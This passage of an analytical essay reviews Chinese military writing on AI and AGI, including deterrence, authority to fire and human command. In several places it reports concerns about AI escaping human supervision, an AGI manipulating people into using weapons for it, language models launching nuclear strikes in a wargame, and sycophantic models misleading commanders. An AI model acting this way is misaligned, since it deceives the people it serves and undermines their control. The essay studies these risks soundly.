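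Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), also civilians, are closer to Rong and Hu. In a study of AI in American weapons, they warn that the spread of AI from conventional to nuclear arms could prompt pre-emptive nuclear strikes and set off an arms race. They propose, among other things, that China build up its own intelligentized forces. Others could see that buildup as a threat too, a problem known as a security dilemma.

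The first-strike argument is most convincing as an account of what leaders might believe. A president might strike first if an AGI persuaded them that it could disarm the enemy, even if it could not, and Rong and Hu's point about overconfidence explains how that could happen. They present this as a danger and do not recommend that China strike first.

Rong and Hu end this part by arguing that AGI is more likely to spread to other countries than nuclear, biological or chemical technology because it is easier to use. They also think countries that lag behind may send immature AGI weapons into battle. Easy spread is plausible for a finished system, which people can copy, but less so for the ability to develop one. The translator's introduction quotes Lin Junyang of the Chinese company Alibaba, who acknowledged in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing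 power as Chinese ones. If AGI needs resources on that scale, a few countries could hold it for some time before it spread.

### Whether AGI would be the ultimate deterrent

Deterrence means frightening an enemy out of acting. Rong and Hu call a deterrent "ultimate" when it is too powerful to use, as nuclear weapons are when each side can destroy the other. They ask whether AGI could have the same effect. It would act quickly and without empathy, leaving little time for the bargaining and second thoughts that sometimes prevent wars. Governments might also overestimate an enemy's AGI because they cannot count it as they count missile silos.

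The authors then reach the hardest choice in the essay, which is whether AGI should have the authority to fire. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A threat deters only if the enemy expects someone, or something, to carry it out.
2. Much of what makes an AGI weapon frightening is that it would act at once and without pity.
3. If a person must approve each shot, the weapon loses much of that effect.
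4. If the AGI can fire by itself, machines decide whether people live or die.

A government must therefore accept either a weaker deterrent or a morally intolerable one. The paper cites a wargame experiment as evidence that the danger is also practical. In the experiment, large language models launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral position.

Nuclear weapons again make the third step doubtful. They deter attacks even though people control them, because a country whose forces can survive an attack has time to decide how to respond. Requiring human approval weakens deterrence mainly when the response must come within seconds, which may be the case with a drone swarm but not with every use of AGI.

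Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an American essay on war after 2030, takes a harder line. It predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements, and that any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even has them supervise from outside it, will lose. If that is right, requiring human approval would ruin deterrence, because an attacker would expect to win. But the prediction depends on the opening battle deciding the war. A country with reserves, allies and room to retreat might lose that battle to a faster AI and still do the attacker more harm than the attack was worth.

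Governments can also give AI only part of the authority to fire. According to Iida, Yuan Yun and colleagues would let AI choose targets and launch attacks in much tactical combat and give it some authority over campaign planning. People would decide when to start and end a war, control weapons that can cause mass casualties, and take direct command of tactical actions in politically sensitive cases.

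This resolves much of Rong and Hu's dilemma, though the levels are harder to separate in practice. Shooting down one aircraft is a tactical decision, but if the aircraft is American it could start a war. Someone would have to recognise the political danger in time to take command, which would be difficult because the decision was delegated for lack of time.

Rong and Hu also overlook a drawback of giving AGI the authority to fire. A deterrent threat includes a promise not to attack an enemy that holds back. If a machine might attack from a neutral position, its owners cannot guarantee that promise. The enemy then gains less from restraint and may destroy the machine first. So the fully autonomous weapon could be the worse deterrent as well as the worse moral choice, at least until its owners could show that it would not fire unprovoked.

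The defence ministry has since publicly rejected the choice that Rong and Hu found intolerable. In March 2026, Jiang Bin warned against algorithms with power over life and death, but he did not address how much refusing to use them would weaken deterrence.

### Supervising a superior intelligence

Rong and Hu ask whether people should give AGI authority to fire, and then whether people could control it at all, since it might one day surpass them. They cite the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent, and research teams who think people may be unable to supervise superintelligent AI. They call the problem "worthy of deep reflection" but do not discuss it further.

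Giving a machine permission to fire is a different problem from controlling a machine more intelligent than its commander. A commander can, in principle, withdraw permission. But if the machine is better than he is at planning, persuasion and concealment, he may be unable to withdraw it, or may never learn that he should. Requiring human approval helps with the first problem but much less with the second, because the person approving depends on the machine for his picture of the battle.

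The essay later insists that AI must remain under human control because people might misuse it in moments of passion and because it will always carry some bias from the people who train it. The translator finds the first reason strange, and it is, since the people who might misuse AI in this way are the ones who would control it. Both reasons show why control would be desirable, but not that people could control an AI more intelligent than they are.

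Rong and Hu also write that AI must be "aligned" to human values. Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue what people want it to. Rong and Hu suggest no method for this and do not say whose values they mean. The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party and would have to settle whose values to use before its engineers could begin.

### Whether AGI would change the nature of war

In the fourth part, Rong and Hu imagine wars that machines fight among themselves. The weaker side might have no chance to act, and a simulation might settle a war before it began. They ask whether an "unmanned" war would still be war. Hu has spent much of his career on wargames, so it is notable that he leaves the question open. A government would have good reason to doubt a simulation that showed it had lost, especially in the AI fog that the essay describes earlier.

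Drawing on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the authors suggest that AI able to use language to tell stories and create ideas could overturn human civilisation without becoming conscious. People might come to worship it as a new "deity". In war, it could form close relationships with people and change what they believed. It could also fake videos, use drones to create a false picture of the battlefield, and turn public opinion, so that an enemy might lose the will to fight before combat began.

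This route to losing control differs from the one Hinton describes. An AGI could persuade people to use weapons for it, without having to defeat its supervisors or seize the weapons itself. Requiring a human to fire the weapons would therefore offer little protection. However, the paper is mostly about malicious people using AGI to manipulate others, which is a more familiar problem than a machine with aims of its own.

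Rong and Hu answer that the form of war may change but its essence will remain. They say war will still compel an enemy to submit, and that its core is "human nature", by which they mean culture, history, behaviour and values. The editor's note had asked about two traits of war, its violence and its coercive purpose. Rong and Hu are sure that war will remain coercive, but they leave open whether "force" still belongs in the definition. If it does not, a successful propaganda campaign could count as a war, and war's essence survives partly because they have defined it more broadly.

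### Whether AGI would overturn the theory of war

Rong and Hu report that large language models have already produced somewhat original views when used to analyse classic works of philosophy, history and economics. They accept that AGI might improve the theory of war in the same way, but say that the science of war also has a practical side, which AGI is "fundamentally incapable of grasping".

The Chinese wording is slightly different. 实践性、现实性却是AGI根本做不到的 means that practicality and reality are things AGI simply cannot *do* or *achieve*, rather than things it cannot grasp. A machine that could not achieve the practice of war might lack only experience, not understanding.

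Either wording of the claim is hard to reconcile with an AGI that equals human intelligence. If the objection is that a machine has never fought, the same is true of most Chinese officers, since the PLA's last major war was in 1979. They learn from exercises, history and simulations, including Hu's, and a machine could learn from these too.

Later contributors to the Military Forum were more confident. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026), writing on how intelligentized war changes military thinking, expect AI systems to collect the lessons of past wars and exercises in huge databases. The art of command would then become something an army can accumulate and improve, rather than the sudden insight of a few geniuses. Li Shuwu (2026), writing a week earlier on putting military theory to use, says intelligent technology is more than a tool because it can reshape how people understand war.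 He wants to use simulations of future combat to enrich military theory. Neither article's argument depends on AGI, and in both, people still judge the results.

### Surprise attack and the editor's afterword

Rong and Hu conclude that AGI will disrupt the concept of war far more than mechanization or informatization did. They urge readers to embrace it boldly but also to be cautious, by understanding it, studying it and strengthening oversight. Their priorities for the coming period are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an enemy's "AGI surprise strike".

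By the Chinese word 突袭, Rong and Hu could mean an attack with AGI weapons, or an enemy who suddenly has AGI when China does not. The translator's note defines the word as a sudden attack and rules out a technological surprise. That is too strict, because Chinese writers also use the word in 技术突袭, a common translation of the "technological surprise" that the American research agency DARPA exists to prevent. An army expecting an attack would want early warning and forces that can survive the first strike, but to prepare for a technological surprise it would do better to watch foreign laboratories and invest in its own research.

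The editor, Ye Chaoyang, added a short afterword about timing. He cites Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. He writes that, as AI progresses towards more general systems, people repeatedly think they have covered 90 percent of the distance and then find they have barely covered 10. An officer who read only the essay might expect AGI soon. The afterword gives reasons to doubt that timing but not AGI's importance.

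Ye's remarks, which end the page, are more encouraging than the essay and leave out its worries about control. He writes that nobody can stop technological progress and that whoever sees its direction most clearly will gain the initiative. He also refers to the "enabling applications" of intelligent technologies, although Rong and Hu use their opening section to argue that "enabling" is too weak a word.

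### What the PLA Daily printed later

The translator claims that the essay's treatment of AGI as a powerful and possibly uncontrollable technology "did not generate a visible follow-on", and that PLA writers in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. Articles from the second half of 2026 support part of this claim, but they do not show what other authors published in the eighteen months after the essay.

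The fear of losing control continued. In the PLA Daily in August, Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao (2026) put loss of control first among the risks of military AI agents, systems that can identify targets, assess a situation and plan actions by themselves. They argue that the more autonomous an agent is, the less predictable it becomes and the more likely it is to depart from its intended goal, perhaps with catastrophic chain reactions. They want several layers of safety valves and emergency mechanisms. In September, Xie Siqiang (2026) of the Academy of Military Science warned in the same newspaper that runaway autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. He was writing for the Xiangshan Forum, an international security conference in Beijing, where China had a diplomatic interest in appearing responsible.

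Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026) come closest to the essay's reasoning. In a PLA Daily article of 12 November, they describe three stages in which combat systems become intelligentized. AI first makes existing forces more efficient, then compels the army to reorganise, and finally lets combat systems perceive, decide and improve by themselves. They call only the first stage "enabling", which reconciles the view that Rong and Hu rejected with the one they defended. People would move from approving each action to supervising, and might eventually have no role in the decisions.

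Like Rong and Hu, these authors warn that the technology is easy to obtain and spreads through many channels. They expect highly autonomous offensive weapons to make conflict easier to start, increase misjudgement and damage strategic stability. Their remedies are more concrete than the essay's. They say that engineers should test a system's stability before anyone uses it, and that a system with low confidence in its answer should hand the decision to a person.

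This is harder because they also want combat systems to keep learning during a war, since they expect the side that improves faster to pull ahead. But a system that has learned in combat for a month is no longer the one that passed the test. Engineers would have to test it again while the enemy's system kept improving, and commanders would be under pressure to skip the test.

None of these three articles mentions AGI or superintelligence. The machines they describe are dangerous because they are fast, opaque and autonomous, and such a machine can go out of control even if it is much less intelligent than the officer responsible for it. The articles do not raise Rong and Hu's more radical worry that a machine might be too intelligent for anyone to supervise. The translator is therefore right that these articles do not discuss AGI by name, but the argument about control continued without the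 term.

Chinese civilians were using the term in public by then. In a June 2026 Tsinghua University report on AI in China and the United States, a chapter by Lu Chuanying compares the two countries' paths to AGI. The university's security centre published the report after Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May to hold government talks on AI.

These military articles barely reflect the autumn's further talks. Sheng and colleagues call for international red lines on military AI but do not mention the agreements Xi and Trump had reached in September. On 25 November, six days after Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, the PLA Daily published Zhang Xicheng's *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026) ("Strive to be first on the intelligentization track"). Zhang compares intelligentized war to a quiz in which China must press the buzzer before its rivals, and warns that a country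 half a step behind may never catch up. He mentions neither the summit nor human control.

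## The view that AI is a tool for faster strikes and supply

Unlike Rong and Hu, most PLA officers and engineers who write about AI discuss using it to find targets, share data, plan strikes and keep units supplied. They usually mean software that already exists or that engineers could hope to build in a few years. If their publications reflect the PLA's priorities, the PLA mainly wants AI to make its present forces faster and better coordinated, and AGI matters little to its plans.

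The best recent evidence that the PLA holds this view comes from the RAND study by Wang and colleagues. They did the work in a RAND centre on the geopolitics of AGI, so they had good reason to notice any PLA interest in it, but the vast majority of the AI research they reviewed was about strengthening weapons, coordinating them and improving the kill chain (杀伤链), the steps from finding a target to striking it and judging the result. They found little about AI acting beyond human control.

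The team's sample of more than 100 articles runs from January 2024 to July 2025. The team found its 16 journals by a "snowball" method, in which each source leads to others. PLA institutions publish some of them. The others are prominent in Chinese AI research or the defence industry, and PLA researchers often write for them. The team also went through all the journal articles by staff of NUDT's College of Intelligence Science. It searched the PLA Daily and the state broadcaster, China Central Television, by keyword, but does not list the keywords.

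The RAND study found one or two articles a month in the PLA Daily on how AI could strengthen kill chains. The writers included a major general in a provincial command and officers of an air-defence brigade, so the interest extends well beyond engineers. But one or two a month is few compared with the newspaper's output on military theory, which Takagi counted at about 370 articles in 2023, or roughly 30 a month. The dominance of kill chains in the RAND study therefore probably comes more from the journals than from the newspaper.

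### Faster kill chains

Wang and colleagues sort the journal research into four themes:

- using AI in the separate steps of the kill chain
- combining information from land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum
- coordinating many machines
- sending and processing data.

Engineers are working on nearly every step of the chain. Some use AI to identify radar jamming or to work out what an enemy radar is doing. Others use it to recognise flight patterns, track ships or guide a missile in the last part of its flight. Four researchers at the Air Force Engineering University wrote about predicting what an unmanned aircraft intends to do, since a defender who can tell a decoy from an attack drone will not waste a missile on it. (Their article dates from 2022, before the study's period begins.)

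Speeding up one step of a strike can save no more time than that step takes. Suppose a unit needs ten minutes to find and identify a ship, five to send the data to headquarters, and fifteen for officers to choose a weapon and approve the strike. Software that identifies the ship a minute after the search begins cuts the total from 30 minutes to 21. Any large further saving has to come from sending the data or making the decisions faster, which helps explain why PLA authors also write so much about communications and decisions.

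In the PLA Daily in January 2025, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, proposed a way to save time on decisions called "order dispatch" (订单派单), a term from Chinese ride-hailing and delivery apps. Headquarters would publish a list of targets in real time instead of deciding in advance which unit should attack which target. Software would then compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do, assign the strikes and complete the kill chain by itself. This would leave officers with far less to decide, but it would not require AGI. Matching weapons to targets is a calculation, though a hard one when the information is poor.

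Better calculations need fuller information, so PLA authors want AI to combine reports from different intelligence systems into a single picture. Systems built for one domain often work in isolation, and a commander might see enemy ships but get no warning of a cyberattack meant to support them.

Most research on coordinating machines is about drone swarms. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District imagined cheap unmanned vehicles that divide tasks among themselves and attack in numbers too large to stop. Researchers at NUDT expect unmanned systems to become as numerous as crewed ones and later to do most of the fighting. Journal articles cover practical problems such as how drones can plan routes, keep formation and divide targets.

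These uses of AI depend on communications, and many of the articles are about increasing bandwidth, reducing delay and coping with interference. That suggests the PLA has not solved these problems. In September 2026, more than a year after the period the RAND team studied, the PLA Daily still described digital infrastructure, with information networks as its foundation, as becoming central to combat power.

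Wang and colleagues doubt that AI can speed up every part of the chain equally. They judge that the models of late 2025 were well suited to finding and classifying targets, but less suited to tactical decisions because they lacked robust "world models", or internal representations of how physical events, causes and human behaviour are related. Automating those decisions would probably take "a step change in the quality of AI". An army that begins with faster targeting could therefore end up wanting much more general systems for tactical decisions.

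The study found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the OODA loop or coordinate many machines, with no concrete applications or published results. However, state television later reported, in January 2026, that NUDT researchers had tested swarm software on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. The broadcast, which Wang and colleagues themselves mention, is evidence of a working experiment but not of the swarm's ability to keep flying while an enemy jams its signals. The purchase notices that Probasco and colleagues examined are better evidence of what the PLA is trying to acquire.

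### From advice to a "command brain"

Takagi read all the articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023, the year after Xi used the word "intelligentization" three times at the Party congress. Of the roughly 370 articles, 132 mentioned intelligentization or the military use of AI. Takagi identified four main areas in which their authors expected AI to help:

- military decision-making, in 40 articles
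- unmanned weapons, in 27
- "cognitive domain operations", which try to influence what people believe and feel, in 14
- awareness of the battlefield, in 10.

Some of these authors expected AI to take on more of a commander's work in three phases. In the first, the commander would ask a language model about similar wars in history. In the second, the model would turn his guidance into plans for reconnaissance and firing, and eventually for a whole operation. In the third, AI would dominate decisions from planning through to combat.

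One argument for expecting the last phase was that AI had outscored more than 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam and 99 percent in a biology olympiad, so it might also surpass most commanders. This argument is weak because commanders, unlike exam candidates, face an enemy who tries to deceive them. Still, a machine that commanded better than most generals would come close to AGI, whether or not the author used the term. Another view in the newspaper was that AI could approach human intelligence but could surpass it only at the "technological singularity". So the PLA Daily carried some speculation about very advanced AI in 2023, though not enough for Takagi to count it as a separate area.

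Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, looked more closely at what a system for commanders might do. The study is a chapter of *The PLA’s Long March toward a World-Class Military* (2025), published by the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American research institute. The chapter draws on PLA Daily articles, Chinese academic papers and earlier foreign research.

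An "intelligent battlefield command system" would gather intelligence, identify targets, assess threats, allocate weapons and plan missions. Much of the computing would happen at the network's "edge", in the units and weapons themselves, so a missile battery could react without waiting for headquarters. A "command brain" would connect the units and weapons, and some authors imagine linking officers to it through brain-computer interfaces.

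The PLA Daily articles discussed in the NBR chapter keep a person in the loop at first but allow that later systems might act alone. Air defence would be an early candidate, because people react too slowly. According to the chapter, AI would also take over part of the command of campaigns, including deciding when to begin and end them and even appointing and removing senior commanders. It would be extraordinary for the Party to give up these powers, given how closely it guards control of the army. In the Academy of Military Science work that Iida summarised, people still decide when to start and end a war. The chapter's list may instead describe powers that commanders would keep, so it needs checking against the Chinese original before anyone relies on it.

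Nouwens considers AI-enabled command a distant prospect. The Chinese publications give no dates and describe the technology as being in its infancy. The PLA already uses simulation for wargames and to train commanders, and simulated battles could also supply data for training a future command brain. The command brain is the most ambitious idea in the literature on AI as a tool, but its advocates mostly describe it by the tasks it would perform, such as allocating weapons, and don't require it to match human intelligence in general.

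### Supply, transport and repair

Faster strikes make supply harder, because a battery that fires its missiles in half the time needs new ones twice as soon. In one of the articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed, Tang Xueqin and colleagues at the engineering university of the PLA's Joint Logistic Support Force call the speed of logistics a critical bottleneck for large, rapid strikes across several domains.

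Local army, navy and air force units have all reported using AI to manage warehouses, and they are moving towards fully automated ones. Researchers have proposed software that predicts how much fuel aircraft will need or changes deliveries as a battle develops. Others are working on driverless convoys. China's large commercial market for driverless vehicles could help the PLA, since software that drives a civilian lorry may need only modest changes to drive a military one on a good road.

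In maintenance, AI can estimate when a part will fail so that a unit can replace it first. Tang and colleagues go much further and describe humanoid robots that would carry 3D printers and make spare parts on the battlefield. But they acknowledge that the robots' energy supply, movement and software reliability remain unsolved.

Chinese media usually describe AI in logistics in more depth than AI in weapons. Wang and colleagues found far more research on AI in weapons than in logistics, so the media coverage doesn't necessarily reflect the PLA's priorities. Editors may find logistics safer to write about. Wang and colleagues found less on medical care, search and rescue, and the protection of supply infrastructure, though journals outside their sample may cover these topics.

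Logistics software could still change the military balance. If the PLA can move supplies faster and with fewer people, foreign estimates of how quickly it could mobilise for war will be out of date. The PLA could make these improvements with much simpler AI than a command brain would need.

### Problems that PLA authors admit

The most persistent complaint is about data. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the CSET study (Bresnick, 2024), drew its 59 articles from a set of 130 published from 2020 to 2022. Authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry researchers wrote 16 and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

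Some of these writers pointed out that China had not fought a war for more than four decades, so the PLA had little combat data to train its software on. Exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy added that personnel recorded some military data on paper and seldom digitised it.

In the articles from 2024 and 2025 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, researchers still complained that they lacked data on underwater environments and complex air combat. They proposed collecting more, agreeing on measurement standards, designing algorithms that learn from small samples, and generating artificial data. Artificial data has a clear drawback for an army without recent combat experience, because a simulated enemy behaves only in ways its programmers anticipated.

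The other main technical obstacles in Bresnick's sample were communications, sensors, cybersecurity, technical standards and testing. Authors noted that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face in war. Varma reports that in July 2026 Xi called for rigorous, combat-oriented "test and evaluation", though he was speaking about the armed forces' combat capabilities in general.

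Many of the experts also doubted AI itself. They called it "weak", meaning suited to specific tasks with clear boundaries, and wrote that it struggled with abstract concepts and could not reason independently. They worried that commanders would not trust recommendations that a system could not explain, and that losing control of a system could escalate a conflict. Nearly all these articles appeared before ChatGPT, and their description of what AI can do is now out of date. Their complaints about data and communications are less dated, because a better model does not create combat records or stop an enemy from jamming a radio link.

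Another difficulty is whether officers can use AI well. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang and colleagues cite, argues that an AI model cannot take responsibility for what it does, so its users must ask suitable questions, understand its limits and establish who is accountable. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", its term for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. AI could help these officers, but those who struggle to judge a situation are also unlikely to notice when the software misjudges it.

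PLA authors propose standard courses and libraries of worked examples to teach officers about AI. An article cited in the NBR chapter recommends teams that pair commanders with scientists. Another, from 2019, warned that the military's funds were "extremely limited" and advised the navy to work out which data it needed before paying to collect it.

AI may also give an enemy new targets. Besides false signals, the RAND team found that PLA researchers worry about fake maps and videos, hidden backdoors in software, and attacks on the computing centres and power plants that AI depends on. Even without interference, a system might invent facts or leave a commander in an "information cocoon", where he sees only what its algorithms select. Some researchers fear that AI will make mistakes so unlike human ones that officers will not think to look for them. Some 2023 PLA Daily articles that Takagi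 read also warned that unmanned weapons could escape control, a danger that hardly appears in the RAND sample.

According to the NBR chapter, some Chinese authors also fear that foreign data sets contain "preset political stances" that could influence Chinese users. One article predicts that cultural differences will lead East and West to build different large models for command, and that war will partly test which culture produces the better model.

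These admissions are strong evidence that many PLA authors are thinking about practical problems with present-day AI. An author who wanted only to impress foreigners would have little reason to mention paper records or officers who cannot make decisions. But people working on AGI would also need data, communications and trained users, so the complaints don't rule out interest in AGI within the PLA.

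### What each sample could miss

The four studies overlap in subject but draw on different kinds of text:

| Study | Texts | Period | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 of them on obstacles | 2020–2022 | Pairs of keywords, then a check of titles and abstracts |
| Takagi | About 370 PLA Daily articles on military theory | 2023 | Every theory article of the year |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries | January 2024–July 2025 | Snowballing for journals, keywords for news media |
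| Nouwens | PLA Daily articles, academic papers and earlier studies | Mainly 2017–2024 | Texts on command systems and simulation |

Bresnick's choice of search terms affects the findings. The search paired terms for AI and machine learning with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", but included no keywords on AGI or logistics. Most of the scholars cited thought that AI could destabilise relations between great powers, but a search for "strategic stability" is likely to find scholars who worry about it.

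Takagi's sample is the best of the four for judging how common an idea was, because it includes every theory article one newspaper published in one year. It cannot show what engineers were building, or whether interest in AGI grew after that year.

The 16 journals in the RAND study include *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Communication Countermeasures* and *Control Theory and Applications*. Journals like these are likely to publish research on guidance, jamming and drone formations. A reviewer for a missile journal would probably reject a paper on whether AGI would end war, or whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, as off topic. Snowballing that starts with technical papers is also likely to miss such arguments, because papers on drone swarms mostly lead to other papers on drone swarms.

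Wang and colleagues argue that their journals are representative because the research in them closely matches the PLA's stated goal of improving kill chains with AI. This match supports their account of technical research, but it does not show that PLA strategists have no other interests, because technical journals would match that goal whatever strategists wrote elsewhere.

*China Military Science*, which publishes longer arguments about strategy, is not on the list. Including it might not have changed the result, since the two articles from August 2026 that Sizov describes also treat AI as a tool. But two articles are too few to judge the journal by, and they appeared a year after the period the RAND team studied.

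The team searched the PLA Daily over a period that includes 21 January 2025, when the newspaper published Rong and Hu's essay on AGI. They do not mention the essay, but they quote Gao and Chen's article on "order dispatch", which the newspaper published two days later.

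## The view that AI must stay under the human commander

The most common view in the PLA Daily is that machines should sort the data and draft options, while a human commander decides and bears the responsibility. Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, traces this position back to at least 2018. One author wrote that year that people remain the "leading factor" in war however far AI advances. In 2025 another argued that AI cannot settle who holds authority in command, because only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war.

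Xi has expressed a similar view of AI in general. Opening a world AI conference on 17 July 2026, he compared it to a "thousand-li horse", a legendary horse that could run hundreds of kilometres in a day, and said that it should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's reporters added that without reins the horse might run wild and escape human control. China Military Online lists a September essay from the Military Forum called 握紧人工智能的“缰绳” ("Keep a tight grip on the 'reins' of AI"). An officer who argues for human command therefore takes little political risk.

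### Who plans and who decides

The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* reports that a PLA Daily article from New Year's Eve 2024 called for AI to remain a "tool guided by human judgment". The article recommends a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", and says that machines should analyse data and suggest actions while commanders make the final decision.

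In the first arrangement, officers write the plan and drones carry it out. In the second, software writes the plans and an officer picks one. The officer has less freedom than he seems to, because he may never learn about a better plan that the software did not propose.

Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu, who work at the same NDU college as Rong and Hu, wrote in the PLA Daily of 12 October 2026 that many foreign armies are building command systems in which AI helps work through the options and people make the final choice. Ukraine's Marichka software, for example, compares the two sides' forces, estimates losses and puts several plans on a map. The commander still chooses the objective, the timing and the forces.

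The same article describes a looser arrangement for Russia's Geran-2 and Lancet drones. Operators mark out an area and set limits, and the drones then search for, choose and attack targets by themselves. A person is in command in both cases, but the Russian operator doesn't pick the individual targets.

PLA Daily authors usually deal with such differences by distinguishing between a human "in the loop", who approves each action, a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop". According to Lim, they hold that commanders can delegate limited autonomy as long as they keep the authority to step in. That authority is of little use if an attack is over in seconds. The New Year's Eve article gives missile defence as an example of an autonomous system in which people typically make the final decision, but missile defence is also one of the tasks for which Yuan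 Yun and colleagues wanted AI to have command authority.

The war in Iran increased the pressure to delegate to AI. In March 2026 Jiang Bin criticised the American use of AI there, but a PLA Daily commentator was more admiring the following month. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that the commentator called the campaign the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations, from intelligence and target identification to planning and assessment. The commentator also urged the PLA to integrate AI faster.

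Its priorities were mainly systems that give early warning, track an enemy in real time and predict its intentions. A commander could use all of these and still make every decision. But if the software warns of an attack three minutes ahead and headquarters needs ten minutes to approve a response, the warning is of little use unless someone approves the response in advance or lets the machine choose it. Sizov described Major General Zhu's August 2026 proposal to automate decisions in real time, which would save those minutes by taking the decision away from the commander.

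### Whether the reasons would hold against a more capable AI

PLA Daily articles mostly defend human command by pointing to the weaknesses of existing AI. An AI that could plan and run a campaign better than any general would lack at least some of these weaknesses.

One reason given in the New Year's Eve article is that commanders respond creatively to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI works within limits set by its algorithms and often lacks originality. But a machine that outperformed every general could not lack originality, since it would have to find opportunities they had missed. The claim that AI cannot reflect on its actions fails for the same reason if it means that a machine cannot learn from a failed plan. The author also objected that AI lacks self-awareness, which might remain true, but a machine could plan brilliantly without it.

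Responsibility is a more durable reason for keeping AI under a human commander, because a court martial cannot punish a machine, however well it plans. But commanders already answer for decisions they did not make, for example when a subordinate follows standing orders and fires on the wrong ship. A general could answer in the same way for a machine he had put in charge. Keeping a person responsible therefore does not require that person to choose the target.

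A very capable machine would also make the commander's responsibility harder to exercise. If its plans usually worked but he could not follow its reasoning, he would risk blame whenever he rejected a plan and lost, while approving it would give him an excuse. Li and Ji warn that an algorithm's speed makes its misjudgements more damaging, and they want human review and a traceable chain of responsibility for software that assesses the results of strikes. The traceable chain would help investigators after a mistake, but the reviewer would still need enough time and understanding to prevent one.

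In an article that People's Daily Online reposted on 3 December 2026, a PLA Daily author argues that AI must also stay under the human commander because people make value judgements. The author credits algorithms with fast calculation, pattern recognition and the ability to process huge amounts of information. People, in the author's view, understand complex situations, grasp the nature of war, make value judgements and bear ultimate responsibility. A better machine might learn to understand complex situations, but predicting an outcome is different from judging whether it is worthwhile. An AI might correctly forecast that 20,000 people would die in capturing an island, but the forecast would not settle whether the island was worth those deaths.

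This is a strong argument for having people decide war aims and acceptable losses, but a much weaker one for having an officer choose which battery fires. The two kinds of decision overlap, though, when the best plan sacrifices one unit to save another.

The New Year's Eve author wanted commanders to make the final decisions partly to guard against errors by "black-box" systems, whose reasoning people cannot inspect. This works only if the commander can recognise some of the errors. Suppose a system drafts 100 plans, five of them bad. The commander rejects three of the bad plans, but also ten good ones that he misunderstands. His veto helps overall only if carrying out a bad plan does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

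A veto over nuclear weapons easily passes this test, because a mistaken launch would be far worse than most delays. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A veto is harder to justify on a ship under missile attack, because rejecting a good plan could sink the ship. As machines improve, they will produce fewer bad plans for a commander to reject, and those that remain may be harder to recognise. Opacity is therefore the strongest reason for requiring human approval when a mistake would be irreversible and there is time to think.

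### Advice that could mislead the commander

A commander who makes the final decision can still decide badly if his information is wrong. Language models sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the American security company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025 and is likely using them for intelligence. The second conclusion rests on a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have supplied a DeepSeek-based model. If that conclusion is right, a false statement could enter an intelligence summary long before a commander is asked to approve a decision.

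PLA Daily authors also worry about the data behind the advice. Some writers Lim read warn that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets, or that narrow data could produce a system that scores well on tests but has little ability. Xie Siqiang wrote before the Xiangshan Forum that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgement.

A November 2026 PLA Daily article on uncertainty in command argued that AI has made the battlefield more transparent, but that uncertainty remains hidden in every link of the chain of command. For example, one program might identify a ship, another predict its course and a third recommend a weapon. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 percent of the time. The commander may see just a ship, a line and a recommendation on his screen, with no sign of the roughly one-in-four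 chance that at least one program is wrong.

Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* describes a PLA Daily article of 9 June 2026 about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. The article called it a "severe threat" as generative AI spreads into command, intelligence and wargaming, and traced it to training methods and human feedback. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

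Suppose a general expects an enemy to land in the north and asks a model whether he is right. The model gathers evidence for a northern landing and neglects the south. The general treats the answer as a second opinion, though it mostly repeats his own. He still makes the final decision, as articles in PLA Daily recommend, but neither he nor the model has checked the other's judgment.

The concern also exists outside China. *Digital yes-men*, from the Dutch Asser Institute, introduces work by Jonathan Kwik, a researcher there, who proposes that armies combine better design with better training. The Dutch army is developing its own language model, DefGPT. A headquarters could also ask its model for an assessment before the general gives his, or for the strongest case against his plan.

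A more capable model would not necessarily solve the problem. If its training still rewarded agreement, it might just find better arguments for what the general already believed.

### How often the newspaper repeats the position

Lim searched about 145,000 PLA Daily articles published from January 2018 to June 2026 and drew a subset of about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. Most of the subset is probably not about AI, since even at the 2025 rate the newspaper would have printed only about 21,000 articles mentioning AI in that period.

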